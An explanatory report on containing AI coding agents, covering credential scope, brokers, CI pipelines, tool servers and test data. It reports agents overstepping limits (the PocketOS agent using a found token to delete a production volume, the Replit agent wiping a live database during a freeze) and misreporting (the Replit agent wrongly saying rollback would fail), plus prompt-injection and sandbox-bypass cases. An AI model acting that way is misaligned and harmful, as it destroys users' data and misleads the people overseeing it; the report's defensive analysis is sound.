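Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. According to Tom's Hardware, he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

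When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That guess is consistent with the task, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, because the model can write a plausible explanation without any record of the cause.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with a single request. The details of the staging task come only from Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* record summarise the case but add no investigation of their own.

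### Where Crane and Railway differ

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root" and can't be limited to an operation, an environment or a resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest kind. He admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

| Railway credential | What it covers | What an agent that found it could damage |
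|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace the user belongs to | All the user's projects, including those shared with other teams |
| Workspace token | One workspace | All of one team's projects |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | That project's production, unless the token covers only staging |
| OAuth grant | The permissions a user has approved for an outside app | Whatever those permissions allow |

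OAuth is a standard way for a user to let an outside program act for them without giving it their password.

Only a credential that excluded production or the deletion of volumes would have saved the database. Narrower tokens, such as a workspace token or a project token for production, would still have covered it. If Abdelwahab's description of the options is accurate, Railway could limit a token to an environment. But his list includes no account, workspace or project token that can change domains but not delete volumes, so part of Crane's complaint stands.

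Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that such copies aren't real backups because the same accident destroys them. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

The recovery shows that the data still existed somewhere, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. A backup that only the provider can find is of limited use to a customer in Crane's position. He couldn't restore the copy himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still hadn't told him whether recovery was possible.

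Crane blames Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway, which let one request destroy a database. Abdelwahab assigns more responsibility to the agent. He says that it bypassed Railway's safeguards by calling an old part of the API directly, and that agents often don't understand the difference between staging and production as well as people do.

People make this mistake too. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a message on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume with the same `volumeDelete` operation on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. That volume also held production data.

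PocketOS was also partly responsible. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete volumes. But even with only the permissions he expected, the token could remove the company's live domains. That already made it a production credential, and an agent could have used it to cut customers off from the service.

### Railway's changes

Before the incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but erased those deleted through the API immediately. It now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too, and also delays the deletion of backups. It has promised to make it clearer what access each token gives.

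Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. A delay fits automated systems better. Abdelwahab notes that CI pipelines and deployment scripts rely on the API carrying out a valid request immediately, and they have nobody present to enter a code.

Railway's delay covers only deletions made through Railway. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, asks Railway to look for disaster backups after an accident inside the database. The command in the title deletes a named group of tables and anything that depends on them, but it leaves the volume in place, so there is no volume deletion to undo.

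Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. The server uses short-lived tokens and doesn't store any on disk. This answers much of Crane's criticism that the server has the same unrestricted tokens as the rest of the API. But an agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he claims that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The server also doesn't remove old tokens from a developer's files.

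### Which controls would have stopped the deletion

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion? | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | No | Nothing, since PocketOS had written rules |
| Approval prompt | Perhaps | The harness asks before running `curl`, and the user reads the command and refuses |
| Process sandbox with broad reads | No | The agent's commands can still contact Railway |
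| Devbox without the token | Yes | Nobody copies the token there, and no other credential on the devbox can delete the volume |
| Staging-only token | Yes, but the agent could still have deleted staging data | Railway checks the environment, production doesn't share the volume, and the account token is out of reach |
| Blocked egress | Yes | The task doesn't need Railway's API |
| Delayed deletion | No, but somebody could have undone it | Somebody notices within 48 hours |

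According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the agent to be careful. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Taken literally, it doesn't cover a request to Railway. Whoever writes such rules has to foresee the dangerous actions or rely on the model to generalise from examples, which it failed to do in this case.

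An approval prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete`, which might have alarmed an attentive user. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so someone who believed the agent was working in staging could have made the same wrong guess as the agent and approved the deletion.

The process sandbox fails because reading the file was enough to obtain the token. Codex's default sandbox also lets commands read most of the user's files, but it blocks their network access, which would have stopped the deletion.

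A devbox protects production only if the token stays off it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether the file with the token was part of the project's repository. If it was, every new devbox would have received the token along with the code. A company that moves its agents to devboxes should therefore search its repositories for credentials first.

The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. If they did, even a staging-only token might have had the right to delete the volume. This agent also went looking for a token when it needed one, so a narrow token does little good if a wider one is still on disk.

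Whether blocking egress would have prevented the deletion depends on what the task required. PocketOS ran its software on Railway, so work on staging may well have needed Railway's API. If the allowlist had included that address, a proxy that checked only the domain name would have allowed the deletion too. Filtering by path wouldn't have helped much either, because the request went to a GraphQL address, which handles many different operations. To block the deletion, the proxy would have had to inspect the contents of the request.

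Removing the token is the most dependable of these controls because it works regardless of how Railway built its API. Delayed deletion still helps in cases that other controls miss. With it, PocketOS would probably still have had an outage until somebody noticed and reversed the deletion, but its customers wouldn't have spent a weekend without their bookings.

### Keeping credentials out

Docker's *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* describes Amazon's coding agent Kiro searching the usual places for AWS credentials inside a Docker sandbox and reporting that the system had none. The developer's keys were on the host, and the sandbox could access only the project folder.

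Docker argues that an agent needs only one credential of its own, the one for its model provider, and that the tools around it should hold all the others. This moves part of the risk to those tools, since an agent can use a tool to do something harmful without seeing the tool's key.

The online shop can give its agent very few credentials for the discount-code repair. A package mirror can supply the libraries without a password, and the password for a database of invented customers can be one that works nowhere else. CI can deploy the change after a person has reviewed it. The agent then needs only access to a model and a way to deliver its branch.

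### Short-lived tokens for each task

If a task does require a credential, the company can create one for that task alone. For the shop's branch, this could work as follows:

1. When the task starts, a service outside the sandbox asks the code host for a token that covers only the shop's repository and expires after an hour.
2. The service passes the token to the sandbox.
3. The code host checks the token's permissions and expiry date with every request.
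4. When the task ends, the service revokes the token. If this step fails, the token still expires.

Expiry mainly protects against someone finding or using a token later. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* reports that an attacker collected more than 50,000 secrets from at least 19,000 machines between 9 and 19 November 2026. Each secret works until it expires or its owner revokes it, even after the vulnerable software is repaired. In the Stony Brook experiment, somebody emptied an OpenAI account about a month after the last images had appeared, by which time a token with a one-hour life would have been useless.

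If the PocketOS token had expired soon after the domain changes Crane created it for, it too would probably have stopped working before the agent found it.

Giving a token a short lifetime does little against immediate misuse. Bots typically used the decoy AWS keys in under a minute, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In so short a time, only the token's scope limits the damage. Long tasks also need a service that keeps renewing the token, so an agent that misbehaves halfway through still has a valid one.

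### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox altogether and adds it to approved requests. Docker Sandboxes includes one. Its steps are simple:

1. The developer stores a key on her own computer, outside the virtual machine.
2. The agent sends a request with a placeholder where the key should be.
3. A proxy on the host checks whether the key may go to that destination.
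4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent can't print the key, save it in a file or send it to an attacker. The agent can still use the key's permissions for as long as the sandbox runs. If PocketOS had put its account token behind a broker, the agent could have sent the same deletion request with a placeholder, and the broker would have added the token. A broker therefore needs either a token with narrow permissions or rules about which operations it will forward.

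*Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains how the third step went wrong in Docker Sandboxes. Developers can install packaged agent configurations called kits, often written by other people. A kit lists the services it uses and the addresses that should receive the keys. From version 0.43.0 in September 2026, Docker recorded the addresses that the developer had approved. But the proxy never checked that record. It checked only that the developer had approved the service, then used whatever addresses the current version of the kit listed.

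A kit's author, or anyone who had taken over the kit, could therefore publish an update that sent a developer's real key to another server. The developer would see no new prompt, and the log would show an ordinary permitted connection.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. He demonstrated it with a dummy Anthropic key and a server on his own machine. Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, use the same code. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, and The Hacker News knew of no attacks using it.

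Kennedy rates the flaw's severity at 6.9 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale, while Docker rates it at 5.6. They disagree over whether the score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. For a developer, nearly all of the harm would be there, since the attacker could spend her money with the model provider or change her code on GitHub but would leave the virtual machine intact.

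The new version enforces the approved addresses. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, it also treats an approval without any recorded addresses as missing. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. In a similar change on 3 November, the broker stopped adding custom keys to requests unless the developer had listed the keys' destinations, according to release notes from Docker (2026).

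Docker had published two other flaws in its handling of credentials on 8 October, according to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026). One, which resembles the defect in Claude Cowork, could let a program in the sandbox add a second credential to a request and so send the data to an attacker's account. The other could return a user's login tokens to the sandbox because only one of two checks on a site's name was case-sensitive.

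Three such flaws in under two months suggest that brokers are hard to build correctly, although they may also mean that researchers have started looking closely at Docker's broker. A broker is still safer than putting the key in the sandbox, because an agent there could send the key out without exploiting any flaw.

Developers can limit the damage from the next flaw by giving each project its own key with few permissions. By default, Docker Sandboxes uses the same stored key for every sandbox on the machine, so one leak affects all of them. Anyone who has used an untrusted kit should also replace their keys, because installing the new version doesn't protect a key that has already leaked.

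### A separate identity for the agent

An agent usually "runs as you", as Docker puts it. Abdelwahab says Railway's API treated the PocketOS request as it would have treated one from a person or a CI job. Railway couldn't apply stricter rules to the agent because the token didn't identify it as an agent.

A company can give the agent its own account on the code host and the cloud service instead of letting it use the developer's. An administrator grants that account the permissions the agent needs, for example to change staging but not production. Each session gets a short-lived token for the agent's account. The services' logs show which actions the agent took, and the administrator can revoke its access without locking out the developer.

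In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine receives a single-session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own. The company hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture.

An agent that inherits a senior engineer's permissions can delete whatever the engineer can. But if a whole team shares an agent with its own account, a new employee might ask it to do something the employee isn't allowed to do. One option is to combine the two approaches and permit an action only if both the agent's account and the person who gave the instruction have permission for it.

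A separate account also works only while the agent uses it. If the agent finds a person's token in a forgotten file, as one did at PocketOS, the service will treat any request the agent makes with that token as coming from that person.

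## Tool calls and code that leave the environment

To fix the online shop's discount bug, the agent has to look up the ticket that describes it, and the fix has to reach the code host and eventually production. These steps involve machines outside the devbox, which may have credentials and network routes that the devbox lacks. An agent can affect those machines through the tools it calls, the code it delivers and the files that other programs later read or run.

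### Tools that run somewhere else

A tool server is a program that offers agents a set of functions. The agent sends the name of a function and its inputs, such as a ticket number. The server runs the function, usually with its own credentials, and returns the result.

Stripe has a central tool server called Toolshed, with nearly 500 tools for its internal systems and the online services it uses. Hundreds of agents share it, so adding one tool can extend what all of them can do, but Stripe configures each agent to request only the tools relevant to its work. Minions get a deliberately small set by default, and engineers can add more groups of tools to their own minions.

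Stripe says it keeps the set small because agents perform better with fewer tools. A small set can also limit the damage an agent can do, but only if the server enforces the limit. An agent with a shell can write its own network requests, so it may be able to call a tool that the harness left off its list. Stripe doesn't say whether Toolshed would refuse such a call.

Stripe has separate controls against destructive tool use, though it doesn't publish their rules. These controls cover only part of the problem. A tool that looks up customer records destroys nothing, but it puts the records into the agent's prompt, and the agent could then send them to someone else with a tool that posts messages.

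### The confused deputy

Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs database queries so that agents can look up orders. The devbox has no password for the live database and no route to it, but the tool server has both. If the agent sends a query that deletes every order, the server forwards it using its own password, and the database runs it because the server is allowed to delete orders.

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy. The deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a caller who lacks it. Here, the server checks its own permissions instead of the agent's, so the agent can exceed its permissions without anyone stealing the server's password or finding a bug in the database. A credential broker with loose rules has the same fault.

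Ordinary programs also call services that have more authority than the programs do. InfoQ (2026) argues that agents make this more dangerous because they can reason about how to exploit the services available to them.

The shop could replace the general query tool with one that accepts an order number and returns the order's status. It could also give the tool server a read-only database login. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. An agent that can only read real customers' records could still disclose them, so the login should cover as few of them as possible.

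Another remedy is to check the caller's permissions as well as the server's. GitLab does this with a composite identity, which requires both the agent and the person instructing it to have permission. The check doesn't help when a senior engineer's agent follows a prompt injection, because both the engineer and the agent may well have permission for the harmful action.

GitLab has also been adding rules for individual tools, so that an administrator can let a tool run freely, require a person's approval each time or block it. Before this, according to GitLab's plan for the feature, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones, with no policy controls. Blocking a tool is a structural limit if the server enforces it, but requiring approval still relies on people, who tend to approve requests without reading them.

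A tool can also change after a company has approved it. Anthropic notes that developers can inspect a tool that runs on their own machine and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on made-up data first. This is sensible, but a successful trial doesn't show that later versions will be safe.

Even a trustworthy tool can return a web page or README that contains a prompt injection. Claude Code and Claude Cowork therefore send tool calls through proxies that can check the results before they reach the model. Anthropic prefers this to searching the logs later, because an upload caused by a prompt injection looks like any other successful, authorised call.

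### A branch on its way to production

After the agent fixes the discount code, its branch passes through several machines, each of which may run the code with different access permissions.

| Step | Where the agent's code runs | What it could reach there |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and local tests | The devbox | Test data and the agent's few credentials |
| CI on the pushed branch | A CI runner | Every secret and network route the runner has |
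| Review | Nowhere, unless the reviewer tries it out | The reviewer's own account, if she runs it on her laptop |
| Merge and build | A build machine | The credentials for storing a new release |
| Deployment | The live servers | The live database and customers' data |

The CI step is the easiest to overlook. Tests are programs that the agent can write or change, and the CI runner, the machine that carries out CI jobs, normally runs them before anyone has read the code.

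If the shop's runner holds the deployment key, a test the agent wrote can read the key and use it to change production. The devbox has neither the key nor a route to the live servers, but the agent can get both by pushing a branch, even if no reviewer makes a mistake.

An agent may be able to run code in the CI pipeline without a test if it can edit the pipeline's configuration file. Many CI systems read that file from the branch they are testing, so the edit takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

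Minions' branches also go through CI before a person looks at them. Stripe doesn't say what secrets its CI machines hold, so it's unclear how much of the devbox's isolation still applies at this step.

The shop can protect the route with a few measures:

- **No secrets for unreviewed branches.** Tests on new branches run on machines without production credentials or routes to production. Only jobs on the protected main branch get the deployment key.
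- **Protected workflow files.** Changes to the pipeline's instructions need approval from a named engineer. For jobs with secrets, the CI system reads the instructions only from the main branch, since approval at the merge comes too late if the new version has already run.
- **Separate build and deployment accounts.** The build account can store a finished release but can't install it. The deployment account can install a stored release but never runs scripts from the repository. A hostile build script could then spoil a release, but it couldn't shut down the live servers directly.

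The shop's caches need the same separation. If tests on an unreviewed branch can write to a cache that the release build later reads, the agent's code can affect the release without being merged.

*GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives an example of the first measure. When someone opens a pull request, the CI system copies the agent's code into a separate sandbox, runs it there and collects the logs. The sandbox can't reach internal networks or the address where Google's cloud machines fetch credentials. But it can reach the public internet to download libraries, so the code under test could still upload the company's source code.

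For GitLab's agents, a configuration file in the repository can list setup commands that run before the agent starts. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*, these commands run outside the sandbox with a token belonging to whoever started the agent. Configuration files therefore need protection, because anyone who can change them can run commands with a colleague's access.

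GitLab reads this file only from the default branch, so an agent's edit on a new branch has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab recommends blocking direct pushes to the default branch and requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to the file.

Public repositories also get code from strangers, who copy the repository (a fork) and propose changes from it through pull requests. GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature runs coding agents in its CI service. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that pull requests from forks don't start these workflows unless the repository's owners allow it. The check for forks compares the two repositories' ID numbers, so renaming a repository doesn't affect it.

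### Fixed steps for publishing

Stripe uses a program called a blueprint to direct a minion run. The model directs steps such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", while "Run configured linters" and "Push changes" are fixed. Teams can write blueprints for special jobs, such as a difficult migration across the whole codebase, and can limit the tools available in each step.

Stripe says the fixed steps save money and give the model fewer chances to make mistakes, but they don't necessarily contain the agent. A fixed push step restricts what leaves the devbox only if the agent can't push by itself. Minions have full permissions on their devboxes, and Stripe doesn't say where it keeps the credential for pushing. If the credential is on the devbox, an agent could run `git push` in the shell and bypass the blueprint.

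GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. Its CI service normally runs every part of a job with the same access, which is convenient for ordinary scripts. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent in such a job could read other programs' secrets and contact any server. GitHub therefore divides the work, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes:

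1. The agent runs in its own container with read-only permissions on GitHub. The keys for the model and for other tools stay in separate containers.
2. If the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, a tool saves the request in a file instead of carrying it out.
3. After the agent finishes, a second model examines the saved requests and code changes. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops and publishes nothing.
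4. Ordinary code discards requests that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, limits their number, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.
5. Separate jobs carry out the remaining requests. Each has only the permissions it needs, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, calls the division "strict privilege separation". It addresses the confused deputy problem by tightly limiting what the deputy can do. An agent under an attacker's control can still request a pull request, but if the workflow's author allows at most three per run, a fourth request fails regardless of its content.

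The second model provides weaker protection. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says the model looks for prompt injections, leaked secrets and malicious code. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text or code that misleads one may mislead the other. The workflow's author can add conventional security scanners, which are less likely to make the same mistakes as a model.

Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the CI machine, and installing second copies in the container would have meant opening the firewall to more destinations. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This keeps secrets away from the agent only if GitHub has covered every folder that contains them.

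Limits on what an agent can publish also can't make up for giving it too much read access. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that in July 2026 Noma Security demonstrated an attack in which a public message to a project steered the agent running a workflow. The workflow could read private repositories and was allowed to post public comments. A filter that looks for passwords may not recognise ordinary private code.

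GitLab's documentation uses the popular name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* says that without strict tool restrictions, all three are present and security depends mainly on human approval. For a workflow that answers public messages, the simplest fix is to remove its access to private repositories.

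### Files that other programs run

An agent can also affect systems outside its sandbox without sending anything, by changing a file that a trusted program uses later.

OpenAI admits that Codex's sandbox doesn't prevent this. Projects often keep their tools in the project folder, where Codex has permission to write. OpenAI's example is a code formatter, which tidies the layout of source code. If the agent adds harmful code to the formatter, and the developer's editor runs the formatter each time she saves a file, the harmful code runs outside the sandbox under her account. She may not see the change in Git's list of edited files, because Git usually ignores installed packages.

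OpenAI relies on a policy control for this remaining risk, training the model to follow the user's intentions. A structural alternative is to run the editor's tools, the tests and the builds inside the sandbox too. A devbox can provide much the same protection if only the branch leaves it, since the altered formatter is deleted with the machine. But if an engineer connects her editor to the devbox to finish the work, the formatter may run there while her credentials are available.

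Some files affect the harness itself. Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a folder before it works there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code processed the project's settings during startup, and those settings could start commands. Opening a stranger's repository just to read it could therefore run the stranger's commands.

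Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before reading or acting on the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet. The fix lets the user refuse before the settings are used, but it still relies on the user's judgement, and someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it will probably accept.

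Instruction files can carry an attack from one task to the next. Anthropic warns that if a prompt injection gets into a file such as CLAUDE.md or into an agent's saved memory, the agent reloads it every time it starts. Replacing the devbox doesn't help if the file is in the repository, because each new machine gets a copy.

At Stripe, one set of rule files guides minions, Cursor and Claude Code. This saves engineers from maintaining three versions, but a harmful line in the main branch could influence all three agents. Rule files contain ordinary sentences, so a reviewer might mistake a harmful edit for documentation. These files should have the same protection as the pipeline's instructions.

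### Review of agent-written code

If an agent adds a backdoor to the discount code and the tests pass, a human reviewer is usually the last person who can stop it from reaching production. Review is a policy control, since it works only if the reviewer notices the problem. Unlike someone answering approval prompts all day, she sees the finished change with its test results, and she can take an hour over it or ask for a new version.

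The shop's code host can refuse every merge that lacks a person's approval. It can also cancel an approval when new code arrives on the branch, so that anything an agent adds after the review needs a new approval. According to GitLab, an administrator of its system can require human approval for every change, and approval from the company's AI reviewer doesn't count towards the required number. These rules guarantee that somebody approves the change, but not that they read it carefully.

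The amount of code to review has grown quickly. Around October 2025, Willison found 1.9 million GitHub pull requests from Codex's cloud version, 84% of them merged, and 247,000 from GitHub's own Copilot agent, 62% of them merged. These percentages don't measure the quality of review, because many developers work alone and can merge their agents' changes without reading them.

The evidence that reviewers are falling behind is better. GitLab (2026) cites a benchmark report by LinearB, a company that measures software teams' work. In that report, changes that involved agents waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer to start as changes made without AI. GitLab sells automated review, so it benefits from presenting this as a problem. The wait might also have causes other than volume, such as reviewers putting off agents' changes because they are larger or because no colleague is waiting for an answer.

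OpenAI hit the same limit in an experiment where people wrote none of the code. @IT's *5カ月でコード100万行を生成してソフトウェア構築 AIコーディングを生かすための工夫とは？* reports that a team of three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The team had other agents do most of the reviewing, and human testing then became the bottleneck. The product was a test version for OpenAI's staff and some outside testers, so a missed fault would probably have done less harm than one in a payment system.

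In *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, 龙 reports on a podcast interview with Tibo Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex. Sottiaux says that an AI security scan checks every pull request at OpenAI and blocks the merge if it finds a problem. He also calls the models superhuman at code review, but he was describing his own company's product. He thinks people should spend their time discussing what a change is for and whether it is worth making.

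That division of labour could help with ordinary bugs, since a model doesn't get tired after reviewing many changes. It is riskier for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can test hostile code against a similar model until the code passes. A human reviewer who asks why a fix to the discount code also changes the login system might notice something that the scan missed.

The shop would need to know what proportion of harmful changes reviewers miss before relying on review, but the LinearB figure measures only delay and Willison's figures only volume. Until it has an estimate, it can limit how many pull requests its agents open and keep its most careful reviewers for the pipeline, the instruction files and the code that handles logins and payments. It can also restrict the live service's permissions. If the program that calculates discounts has no permission to delete orders, a backdoor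 in it can't use that program's credentials to delete them.

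## Development data and tasks that need production

The online shop's agent needs customers, orders and a payment service to test its repair of the discount code. The real ones are in production, so the devbox has to provide substitutes. These keep live data and services out of the agent's reach, but they differ from production in ways that can hide faults in the agent's code.

### Substitutes for live data and services

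Synthetic records are invented, so no customer suffers if the agent leaks or erases them. A script might create 500 customers and a few thousand orders. But the records contain only the cases their author thought of. Suppose the shop's live database has some orders from 2019 with no currency, because the old checkout didn't record one. If every invented order has a currency, a fix that can't handle a missing one will pass all the tests on the devbox and then fail in production.

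A masked copy is real data in which a program has replaced the names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones. The program uses the same replacement for a customer everywhere, so orders still match their buyers. The odd orders from 2019 remain in the copy, so the tests would reveal the fault. But a masked copy protects customers less well. A postcode, a date of birth and a list of purchases can identify someone without a name, and a program that masks the address column may miss an address that a customer typed into the delivery notes. Masking can also remove details that break software, such as an apostrophe in a surname. Masking has to happen before the data reaches the devbox, because an agent that masks the records itself has already read them.

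With a seeded database, each task gets its own copy of the same prepared data, which may be synthetic or masked. An agent can then empty a table without spoiling another agent's tests. The vendor fn2 loads test data into a fresh database, shuts it down cleanly and saves an image of the disk. Without the clean shutdown, each copy would first have to repeat the database's recent changes, as it would after a crash. In fn2's own test, a copy was ready in 283 milliseconds, and nine running databases shared 454 MB of storage.

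Seeded databases are usually small, so they hide problems that appear only with more data or more users. A search through 1,000 orders may finish instantly, while the same search through 50 million makes an online shop unusable. A database with one user also won't show what happens when two customers try to buy the last item at the same moment.

A simulated service accepts the same requests as a real one and returns plausible replies. With a simulated payment service, the shop's agent can test the checkout without charging anyone. If the agent sends a deletion command to a simulated cloud, no real server is deleted. Amazon now offers a simulation of its cloud, AWS Emulator, which developers can run on their own computers. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote all of its code.

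A simulation can hide faults by being too lenient. It may approve every card, while the real payment service declines some and confirms others late. It may also carry out a cloud command that the real service would refuse for lack of permission. Staging can catch some of these faults before customers see them.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people build and publish apps by instructing an agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to production. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries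 returned nothing. As in the PocketOS case, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said that "the rollback did work". Vanlightly notes in a blog essay that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice. Users should check the recovery options directly instead of relying on the agent that caused the damage.

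Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". According to SFist, the company started separating development and production databases automatically that weekend. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. The freeze had failed because the database still accepted the agent's commands, and separating the databases addresses that problem.

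### Two databases behind one name

An app needs an address and a password to connect to its database. On Replit, it reads both from a setting named `DATABASE_URL`. According to Replit's current documentation, in the user's workspace and the agent's sessions this setting points to the development database. The published app receives a different value, which points to the production database.

The same code therefore works in both places, but if the agent runs a command in the workspace to delete every table, it affects only the development database. Replit says its agent can't modify the production database.

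The documentation also describes several ways in which development work can still affect live data, or in which the separation may be missing:

- **Publishing.** When the user publishes, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to production. If the agent deleted a column, publishing can delete the live column and its contents. Replit warns about such changes and asks the user to approve them.
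- **Other connections.** An app may use a database outside Replit, or have a database address written into its code. Replit's two values for `DATABASE_URL` don't separate anything there, so an agent that finds the address of an outside production database may be able to change it.
- **Older databases.** For apps whose development database is still on Replit's previous system, the user has to switch on a separate production database when publishing. Copying an app on that system also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's case.
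- **Manual changes.** A user can turn on editing for the production database and change live records by hand.

The user can also see the production address and password in the publishing settings. Replit advises against pasting them into a chat. Pasting them into the agent's chat would give the agent the access that the separation was supposed to remove.

### How snapshots and rollback work

Rollback depends on snapshots, which are saved states of a system. Replit makes them while its agent works and calls them checkpoints. Plushcap's *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, a summary of an article by two Replit engineers, says that each project's files are on a virtual disk backed by Google's cloud storage. The disk uses a technique known as copy-on-write. In outline, saving and restoring a project works like this:

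1. The storage system divides the disk into small blocks. To take a snapshot, it saves a list of the blocks in use, without copying their contents.
2. When the agent changes a file, the system writes the new contents to a new block. The snapshot's list still points to the old block.
3. Replit records the code in Git and keeps a matching version of the development database.
4. If the user asks for a rollback, the system restores the old list of blocks, the old code and the matching database.

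GUVI reports that a snapshot takes the same time whatever the size of the project, because step 1 copies only a list. Speed matters if an agent needs a snapshot before every risky step. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says slow snapshots were its main difficulty with Amazon's ordinary virtual machines.

A rollback has to restore the code and the database together. Suppose the agent renames the column `discount` to `discount_rate` and changes the code to match. If the programmer restores only the code, the old code will query a column that no longer exists. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a checkpoint also includes the agent's conversation, so the agent doesn't continue from instructions about work that the rollback removed.

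A user can view an earlier version before restoring it. Neon, which hosted Replit's older databases, says Replit requested a separate branch of the database as it was at the exact time of the checkpoint. Neon typically kept up to seven days of history. Some of these details may have changed, because Replit has since moved new development databases to its own system and, according to *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026), rebuilt its sandboxes on microVMs.

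To preserve running programs, a snapshot has to include their memory as well as the disk. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes Firecracker snapshots that contain both the disk and the memory of every running process. Machines started from the same snapshot begin with identical memory, so two of them may generate the same supposedly unique order number or secret key unless the developer prevents it. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies copy-on-write to memory as well as files, so an agent can try several approaches from the same point in a running program.

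### Damage that rollback can't reverse

Separating the databases prevents an agent from deleting live data, while rollback repairs some of the damage after a deletion. In the expected-loss formula, separation removes the live database from the sum, and rollback only lowers the cost of harming it. Some of the cost remains even when the restored data is complete:

- **Disclosed data.** If the agent uploads customer records, restoring the database doesn't remove the recipient's copy. If it discloses a key, somebody has to replace the key.
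- **Sent messages.** An email to 3,000 customers stays in their inboxes.
- **Payments and deliveries.** The shop can refund a card charge with a second transaction, but it may not be able to recover a parcel.
- **Changes elsewhere.** A snapshot of the devbox doesn't include the ticket system or the code host.
- **Lost time.** Customers who couldn't order during an outage may have bought from another shop.

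Rollback can repeat some of this harm. Vercel's *Snapshot and Restore* warns about operations that are unsafe to run twice. If the agent emails the customers and the programmer then restores an earlier snapshot, the agent may send the same emails again because the restored conversation no longer shows that it already sent them.

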